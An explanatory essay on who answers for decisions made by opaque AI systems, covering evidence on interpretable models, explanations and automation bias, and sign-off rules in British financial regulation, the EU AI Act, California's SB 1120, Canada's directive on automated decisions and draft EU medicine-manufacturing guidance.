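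Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points system, so that the calculation is itself the explanation. She compares COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict reoffending, with three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A form with two entries leaves much less room for mistakes, and the defendant can check it.

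Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, contrary to a common assumption, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful entries. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different methods came within 1% of each other on the same data. Because the team could see what a model was doing, they found errors in the data, and fixing those improved accuracy much more than changing the method had.

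Later comparisons mostly support her. Many test additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each entry and add the contributions together. Each contribution is drawn as a curve that anyone can inspect. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven other methods, five of them opaque, on 20 datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard the result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability.

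Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends on complicated combinations of inputs, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. A lender also can't know in advance which readable method will suit it. When Billa and colleagues tried such methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction problems, no method was reliably best, and the data features they measured didn't predict which would do best.

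Pryce's network works on a table of incomes, debts and payment records, the kind of data Rudin has in mind. The lender should at least have built a readable additive model and compared the two. If the readable model wrongly refused 5.2% of good applicants and the network 5%, the lender would be leaving every applicant without an explanation to avoid two wrong refusals per thousand good applicants. The argument doesn't extend as easily to systems that read free text or photographs, because nobody has a readable model of similar ability to replace them.

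### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw the whole formula, which was certain to be an accurate explanation of the prediction. People who saw a short formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw the formula were less able to spot and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

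Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, including judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI's advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

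The models are much better now, but a recent experiment found the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing cars, to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and half the participants also saw an explanation. The researchers chose the advice so that it matched the judgement of three car experts exactly 75% of the time.

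| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The first difference is statistically significant and the second isn't. Explanations therefore raised the share of correct decisions by two to four percentage points, but only because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. If the system had usually been wrong, agreeing with it more often would have made their decisions worse.

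The researchers also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People were more willing to follow the overall advice when the two verdicts agreed, although agreement in this experiment did not indicate whether the advice was correct. They ignored conflicts between the verdicts. This should worry any organisation that has a second AI model check the first and shows a reviewer that both agree.

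The participants were members of the public earning £2.50, and a trained underwriter might do better. But other research has found the same pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found that AI advice improved people's decisions but that adding explanations didn't improve them further.

### Whom people blame

Explanations may also affect who gets the blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that people are more likely to see a system as blameworthy if it appears to give reasons, and that this draws attention away from its developers. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. It also warns that explanations can shift blame onto the people whom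 a system judges. A letter that tells an applicant what income would have secured the loan can easily make the refusal seem like the applicant's own fault.

Later evidence counts against part of this plausible argument. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested blame directly in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which covers three studies with 1,153 people in total. How much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users did not depend on whether the system could produce explanations. The studies do not settle whether an explanation makes people blame the applicant.

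### What human review adds

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a machine's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some insist that officials remain free to overrule it, and some require the oversight to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because having a reviewer reassures people. In his view, the reviewer can then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system, and to submit that evidence to public scrutiny.

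One reason people miss a system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

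People also reject correct advice. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, correcting an error in 9.7% of all cases and introducing an error in 20.8%. They were right 64% of the time on average, but would have scored 75% by accepting all of the AI's advice. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

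Simple arithmetic shows how demanding review is. Suppose a system that makes yes-or-no decisions is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and a reviewer overturns a fraction *w* of its wrong decisions and *r* of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

*(1 − a) × w > a × r.*

If a system is right 95% of the time, human review reduces its total errors only when the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects (*w*) is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions they overturn (*r*). A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors makes the results worse overall if they also overturn more than about 2% of the correct decisions.

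Human review looks much more likely to help near the lender's cut-off. The lender's experimental loans suggested that 47% of refusals of applicants with scores from 0.45 to 0.49 are wrong. A reviewer would reduce the number of errors in this group by overturning wrong refusals 13% more often than right ones. It therefore makes sense to give reviewers the cases in which the network is least certain, including the applicant with 0.47, rather than a few cases from across the whole range of scores.

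### Signing in batches

All of these experiments at least gave people time to look. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that a system at the American health insurer Cigna compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time, without opening the patients' files.

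Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software, with no AI, and that nobody went without care because the claims were for treatment patients had already received. The software's simplicity is a reason to take the case more seriously. A rule that matches codes is repeatable and easy to explain, and every denial carried a doctor's name, yet the doctors didn't review the claims, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. California has since passed a law on insurers' use of AI, but it is easier for a law to require that a doctor make the decision than to ensure that the doctor reads the file.

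### When reviewers did catch errors

Human review has sometimes worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and the staff didn't know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the staff were more likely to go against the score when it was wrong than when it was right.

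They had good information of their own, which the used-car participants mostly lacked. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so a score that didn't fit stood out. Other experiments also suggest that independent information helps. *Is That Clear?* reports that a study of language models found users rejected more incorrect answers when they could see sources, whereas explanations encouraged reliance. A source lets readers check the answer, while an explanation mostly gives them the system's reasons for it. Mishra and colleagues mention that explanations containing an inconsistency did help, because people relied less on the system specifically when it was wrong.

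Making people think before they can accept a system's advice, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first, reduces overreliance. It takes more effort, though, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people rate such systems less favourably. Overreliance also falls when people have more to gain from checking the advice, but a reviewer whose manager counts only finished cases has an incentive not to check.

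An underwriter who assesses the refused applications without seeing the score would meet most of these conditions. They can't defer to a number they haven't seen, and they can telephone the applicant. If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year and allows ten minutes for each review, the work would take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time jobs.

Pryce can also test the reviewers the way she tested the network. Her staff could take past loans that borrowers repaid without trouble, present them as new applications that the network has refused, and mix them in with the real ones. If the underwriters approve 60 out of 100, they catch roughly 60% of wrongful refusals. A matching set of loans that went bad would show how often they approve people who won't repay. If they approve both sets at the same rate, the review adds nothing. Pryce should run this test before she puts her name to the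 review.

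## Which laws name a person who must sign or answer?

Joan Pryce signed a form because the lender's own procedures required it. Whether any law requires a signature depends on the country, the industry and whether a company or a public body makes the decision. Some laws require a qualified person to make or confirm every decision of a certain kind, and others require someone to supervise the system while it runs. Britain's financial rules make senior managers answer for whole areas of a business, whether or not they have signed anything about a particular system. Pryce can supervise a network she can't explain, but if she had to approve each refusal on its merits, she would need her own grounds for refusing.

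### Answering for part of a business

British financial firms operate under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when it proved very hard to hold individual bankers responsible. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

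Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. The firm must give it to the regulator, so after a failure the regulator already has a record of whose job it was.

The responsible person may not be the one who signed the form. Whether a "head of consumer credit" counts as a senior manager depends on the type of firm and how it divides up its top jobs. If Pryce isn't one, whoever above her has consumer lending in their statement answers to the regulator, even if that person has never heard of the network. For simplicity, suppose that the lender is a bank and that consumer lending is in Pryce's own statement.

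To penalise Pryce under the main duty, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that she was responsible for the activity in which it happened, and that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Parliament at first legislated to put the burden of proof on the manager, but reversed this before the regime began. Senior managers must also follow a code of conduct. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it requires them to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The regulators can fine a manager, censure them publicly or ban them from senior jobs.

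This does little to help the refused applicant directly. One mistaken refusal is unlikely to be a breach, and the regulator wouldn't need to know how the network produced the 0.47 unless the network was treating a whole group of people badly.

A case from before the current wave of AI shows what the regulators look for. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly tested its supplier's assurances that the platform was ready. The PRA did not fault him for being unable to explain the software. Pryce would be in similar trouble if she had relied on a salesman's presentation when she signed her form.

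### What are reasonable steps for an AI tool?

Addleshaw Goddard thinks managers can already learn a good deal from past cases of this kind. They should consider carefully what a new AI tool is for and what it depends on, examine how it was prepared and tested, take care over its approval, and keep measuring how well it works. Pryce could do all of this for a network that nobody can explain.

It is less clear which manager has to do it. The FCA and PRA told Parliament that firms don't need a dedicated senior manager for AI, so at many firms the job will tend to fall to the chief operating officer, who usually runs the technology, or to the chief risk officer. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to these two, since each must take reasonable steps within their own area. Three or four people at the lender might therefore all be answerable for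 one network. Kiener thinks answerability should work this way, with no one's share reduced because others are also answerable.

Senior managers must also be able to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Critics told the FCA that it was unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA replied that a degree of understanding was reasonable to expect of someone so senior. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) adds that the FCA does not accept outsourcing as an excuse, and that it treats the quality of a model's data as a conduct issue as well as a technical one. Firms risk enforcement if the people making decisions don't understand the data's limitations.

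This last point could count against Pryce, whose validation tests left out everyone the lender had refused under its old rules. She could know about this gap without understanding how the network works. A manager who had never asked where the test data came from would be harder to defend than Pryce, even if that manager's model were perfectly readable.

It is less clear whether "understanding" also includes explaining particular decisions. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* describes evidence that two FCA executives gave to Parliament. Jessica Rusu said the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", while David Geale stressed the explainability and governance of models, particularly where their decisions affect consumers. No rule in the Senior Managers regime requires a model to be explainable, but Geale's remark offers little reassurance to a lender that can't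 explain its network's decisions.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard tests the regime with a hard case. A senior manager introduces an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations that nobody can yet remove, and safeguards reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month, and 95% of them get the same outcome as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm believes there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present rules.

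Under FCA guidance, culpability depends partly on whether the manager's conduct was deliberate. That doesn't help much here, because the manager deliberately approved the tool but did not deliberately harm anyone. Culpability also depends on whether the conduct fell below a reasonable standard. Judging that requires facts the example leaves out, such as the size of the pilot. If a tool fails in 5% of cases, a pilot of 20 cases has a 36% chance of showing no failures (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). With 100 cases the chance is below 1%. A manager who relied on 20 cases has a much weaker defence than one who relied on 1,000, knew the failure rate and could say why it was acceptable. How quickly the manager acted once customers began to complain would also matter, because the duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones.

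An unexplained but tested system could therefore probably pass. The manager's best evidence would be the test results, the warnings she received and what she did about them. Repeatability makes that evidence stronger, because she can show exactly which version she approved and run the failed cases again. But a probable pass is little reassurance to someone who could lose her career, and managers have been asking the regulator to be more definite.

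### What Parliament asked for

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, reported that insurers and international banks in particular were already using a lot of AI, and that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks. Some witnesses had told the committee that senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools, especially the harm they might do to consumers. The committee also received evidence that uncertainty about personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI at all.

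The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on accountability and on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. The guidance on accountability would include how much assurance senior managers should have about AI under their control before it harms somebody. The committee also recommended stress tests for AI-related shocks and closer supervision of the big AI and cloud providers. These recommendations were not binding, as Covington's *UK financial services regulators’ approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) points out.

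A week later the FCA began the Mills Review of how AI could change retail financial services. Its report made seven recommendations, but the Senior Managers regime would stay unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applied to AI that acts autonomously.

The FCA published the promised document, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. It is meant to help firms apply existing rules, and it collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and the schemes in which it lets firms try out AI systems. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carried an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the document covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability,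 and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks). O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlighted its warning to firms about depending too heavily on outside suppliers.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this helped. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and to keep evidence that they meet its expectations, because supervisors would be looking more closely. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expected enforcement to follow.

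In November the FCA published further guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on AI agents that can move money, arrange borrowing or make investments for a customer. It sets out what the FCA expects of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, writes that responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether they built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage them in real time and under stress. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the regulator also wants clear limits on what agents may do.

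Albu's list is the most specific account so far of what "understanding" means to the FCA. Everything on it concerns the system as a whole, and a firm could satisfy it with tests, limits and a way to switch the system off. But it was written with agents in mind, and Pryce can't learn from it whether one wrongful refusal in 20 is acceptable. The committee asked what level of assurance is enough, but the FCA has been much clearer about who must supply the assurance than about how much they need.

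Under a proposal described in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, firms could fill some senior roles by notifying the FCA instead of waiting for its approval. People in those roles would still be named and have a statement of responsibilities, but nobody outside the firm would have vetted them beforehand.

### Accountability without a reviewer

None of these documents requires a senior manager to have a person check each decision, and some financial officials doubt that this would be the best safeguard. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

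Most evidence on human review suggests that people who check an accurate system can easily add more errors than they remove. A manager who must answer for the error rate has a reason to find out whether reviewers lower it. If a rule only requires a reviewer, she has a reason to hire one whether or not that reduces errors.

Still, the officials' position gives up part of the responsible-person rule. If Pryce answers for the system and nobody examines individual refusals, no one has considered whether this applicant should get a loan. She can be asked whether the network was fit for use, but it would make no sense to ask why she refused the applicant, because she didn't make that decision.

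### Supervising the system

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign this oversight to "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

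Under Article 14 the overseers must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation to monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The log requirement is modest, since an applicant might complain after the log has been deleted, and a log that doesn't record the model and software versions wouldn't be enough to replay the decision.

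The overseer described in the Act is almost the opposite of the person in Elish's moral crumple zone, because training, authority and a stop button give the overseer some of the power that the pilots and technicians in her cases lacked. But the drafters could only require the conditions for good oversight. Knowing about automation bias does not cure it, and an organisation could satisfy every item on the list and still have overseers who miss most errors. Mixing planted cases in with real ones, as Pryce suggests, would reveal those misses, but neither article specifically requires it.

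An overseer can interpret an output correctly, as the third item on the list requires, without knowing what produced it. Interpreting 0.47 correctly means knowing that it estimates the chance of repayment, that the lender's experimental loans supported that estimate, and that it doesn't establish whether this applicant would have repaid. A tested but unexplained system could therefore probably satisfy Articles 14 and 26, although another article gives some affected people a right to an explanation, which is a separate requirement.

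Neither article requires the overseer to sign anything or be identified to applicants. If the organisation breaks the rules, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the lower figure applies to small firms). The Act sets no penalty for an overseer who doesn't pay attention.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. No one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Member states can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if their law treats it as disproportionate, and such waivers exempt many of the cases where a false match could do the most damage.

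The word "separately" matters because two checkers catch more false matches when their mistakes are independent. If each misses 30% of false matches, both will then miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If the second checker sees that the first has said yes and goes along with it, the figure stays at 30%. Even two people who never speak may find the same pairs of faces hard to tell apart, so the true figure will usually be between 9% and 30%.

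An unexplained system can meet this requirement fairly easily, because the checkers can compare the faces in the two photographs themselves without knowing why the software matched them. Their comparison resembles the biopsy in Robbins's example of the suspicious mole, but nobody can check a loan refusal by looking at it.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so European lenders don't have to appoint overseers under the Act until then. It also postponed the rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

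### Making each decision

California goes further for health insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an AI system, algorithm or other software tool to deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must review and consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

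Even before SB 1120 amended it, a section of California's code required an insurer's health plan to name the professional responsible for turning down a request, and to give that person's telephone number, in its letter to the patient's doctor. Most other rules on automated decisions have no such requirement. This is about as close as any current law comes to the full responsible-person rule, because it ties each refusal to one qualified person whom the doctor can call.

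Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and the company's defence that its system involved no AI would not help under SB 1120, which covers any algorithm or software tool. An average of 1.2 seconds a claim would not count as reviewing and considering a medical history either. But the law sets no minimum time, and a patient who receives a denial can't tell how long the doctor spent on it. To find out, a regulator would have to demand the insurer's internal records, much as ProPublica's reporters had to obtain Cigna's.

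California law can allow a tested but unexplained system as long as it only approves requests. The ban covers denials, delays and changes, so the health insurer that Buijsman described could keep its arrangement. Even a network that was right 99.9% of the time could not issue a denial.

The software may also advise the physician, under conditions that are harder for an opaque system to meet. It must base its output on the individual patient's history and circumstances, not solely on data about groups. It must not discriminate, regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy and reliability. Counterfactual tests would help meet the first condition. If the insurer changes the patient history given to the software and the recommendation never changes, the software is ignoring that history. A different recommendation would show that the history affects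 the output, though perhaps not in a way a doctor would accept. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, and the state regulator can also impose penalties. The plan is liable for these, not the physician named in the letter, who answers separately to the medical licensing board.

European drug law also requires a named person to certify each batch of a medicine. That person certifies a tested product, whereas the Californian physician has to judge a patient.

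The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or help to make administrative decisions about people outside government. Before a department uses one, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else chosen by the department's head, must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score puts the system on one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with small and easily reversed effects to Level IV for those with very serious and irreversible effects. The level determines how much human involvement the system needs.

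At Levels I and II the system may decide on its own. At Levels III and IV people must intervene at specific points, and a human must make the final decision. The head of the department must also approve the system as a whole at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must do so at Level IV. In approving the system, they accept responsibility for letting it take part in cases that a much less senior official decides.

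This is a sensible way to ration human attention, but much depends on the boundary between Levels II and III. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a department whose answers place it just below the boundary avoids having to assign a person to make the final decision in every case. Publication is the main check on overly optimistic answers. A human final decision can also become what Wagner calls quasi-automation if the official has too little time for each file.

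An unexplained system would have difficulty complying with Canada's directive at any level where people can be refused something that matters to them. The directive requires testing before launch and monitoring afterwards, which Pryce's network could pass. But it also requires the department to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made, and good test results don't meet that requirement. A department that ignores the directive faces whatever measures the Treasury Board thinks appropriate, but no court fines the assistant deputy minister.

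### What must a public official find out?

England has no equivalent of the Canadian directive, but its judges have long expected ministers and officials to inform themselves before using a legal power. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty already covers AI tools.

The duty takes its name from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in 1976. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new councillors decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils quickly before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and used a statutory power to order it to follow the original plan.

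The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the practical difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was good. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

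Later judges have limited this duty. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to look into and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2019 that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

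Huq applies this to officials who decide using a machine's recommendation. English data protection law provides special safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated, but they no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the recommendation largely determined the result. Huq thinks the official who signs should then have to inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the AI system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

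Suppose a council officer decides who gets an emergency hardship grant, and a frozen network gives each applicant a score. She needs to know little about the network if she uses the scores only to choose which file to open first. But if she refuses nearly everyone who scores below 0.50, her decisions depend heavily on the network's reliability. She should at least know what it was built to predict, whom the developers tested it on and how often it was wrong. If they tested it only on people applying for bank loans, it may be unsuitable for people in sudden need, however accurate and repeatable it was for the loan applicants.

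The legal scholar Paul Craig wants judges to be stricter, at least where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk, because he doubts that the usual test is demanding enough. Huq replies that it can be, because when an official relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system may be so important that deciding without it is irrational. Huq's approach needs no new law, but the test is lenient. An official who had read a favourable two-page summary of the validation would probably pass it, even if an expert would have spotted the gaps.

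The Court of Appeal has already ruled on a public body's ignorance about its software, though under a different duty. Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, the court found that South Wales Police had broken this equality duty in their use of live facial recognition. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer would not reveal its training data. The court did not find that the software was biased. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but this was not enough to meet the duty.

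The police could presumably have complied by having someone test the software on enough faces of each sex and from different ethnic groups. They would not have needed to know how it recognised a face. If courts accept Huq's argument, the same should be true under *Tameside*. A well-tested system could then pass without an explanation, while an untested one would be hard to defend however many officials had signed.

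If a challenge succeeds, the court usually cancels the decision, and the authority must then decide again with better information. It may well reach the same result. The official faces no penalty, and none of this binds a private lender like Pryce's.

The table sets out the rules side by side. "Tested" means that the system has performed well in validation for the use in question.

| Rule | Who is named | What they sign or confirm | What they must understand | Sanction | Could a tested but unexplained system pass? |
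|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers regime (Britain) | The senior manager for that part of the business | A statement of responsibilities | The system's risks, its controls and the limits of its data | Fine, censure or ban for the manager | Probably |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | An overseer whom the organisation appoints | Nothing, but they can override or stop the system | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output | Fine for the organisation | Probably, under these two articles |
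| AI Act, remote biometric matches | At least two competent people | Each match | Enough to check the match themselves | Fine for the organisation | Yes |
| SB 1120 (California) | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Each denial, delay or change of care | The patient's history and the clinical issue | Criminal or regulatory penalties for the health plan | Only to approve care, or to advise |
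| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | A senior official for the system and, at Levels III and IV, a human decision-maker | The impact assessment, and the final decision at the higher levels | How and why the decision came about | Measures that the Treasury Board chooses | Unlikely |
| *Tameside* duty (England) | The minister or official who holds the power | The decision | The facts of the case and, if Huq is right, the tool's suitability and reliability | A court cancels the decision | Probably |

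## Do any regulators accept tested, repeatable performance in place of an explanation?

Many of the sign-off rules don't mention explanation, so an unexplained system could pass them. Two groups of regulators have dealt with the question more directly. Inspectors of medicine factories in the European Union have drafted rules that would bar an AI model from critical work unless it is repeatable, and would also require much more. American bank supervisors don't require repeatability, but they come closer to accepting good test results from a model that nobody can explain.

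### Signing for a batch of medicine

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, a manufacturer in the EU may not release a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a similar subject and at least two years' practical experience. They record in a register that the factory made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's licence. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

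A batch may contain hundreds of thousands of tablets, and the Qualified Person examines almost none of them. He or she signs on the basis of manufacturing records, laboratory tests of samples, and colleagues' checks, which EU guidance lets the Qualified Person rely on if there is good reason to trust them. The Qualified Person's role is therefore somewhere between that of Joan Pryce, who signed once for a whole system, and that of the Californian physician who has to decide each denial of care.

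Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug. Inspectors check every vial for cracks, and the manager wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a frozen neural network. If the network lets a cracked vial through, the drug inside may be contaminated, and the Qualified Person will have certified the batch containing that vial.

### Which models may do critical work?

The rules for such a network are still a draft. In July 2025 the European Commission began consulting on a new AI annex to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the standards that medicine factories have to meet. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates.

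The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of the factory's data. A model used this way must be static, which the glossary equates with frozen, and must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use a model that keeps learning, as Matthias's lift did, or one whose output might vary. The camera's network meets both requirements.

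The draft bans generative AI and large language models from critical work. It presents the ban as a consequence of the two conditions, introducing it with "Following the above". But a language model can meet both conditions, as the one in Suzuki's system did. A factory that used such a model in critical work would still break the ban, even though the stated reason no longer applied, because the ban covers the whole class. In less critical work, such as drafting a training document, a factory may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

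### What the tests have to show

Before the network is tested, a "process subject matter expert", someone who knows this manufacturing step well, must take responsibility for a detailed description of the network's task, covering all the inputs it is likely to receive, including rare variations. Such an expert is also responsible for the pass marks, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the network replaces. The factory therefore has to measure how well its human inspectors perform, which many organisations have never done.

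Overall figures can hide a serious weakness in one group, so the test data must include enough cases from every relevant subgroup. Suppose the factory tests the network on 500 cracked vials, 50 of which have only hairline cracks. The factory's inspectors catch 92% of the vials with hairline cracks and 92% of the others.

| | Vials | Caught by the inspectors | Caught by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
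| Large cracks | 450 | 414 (92%) | 441 (98%) |
| Hairline cracks | 50 | 46 (92%) | 29 (58%) |
| All cracked vials | 500 | 460 (92%) | 470 (94%) |

The network beats the inspectors overall while missing 21 of the 50 hairline cracks.

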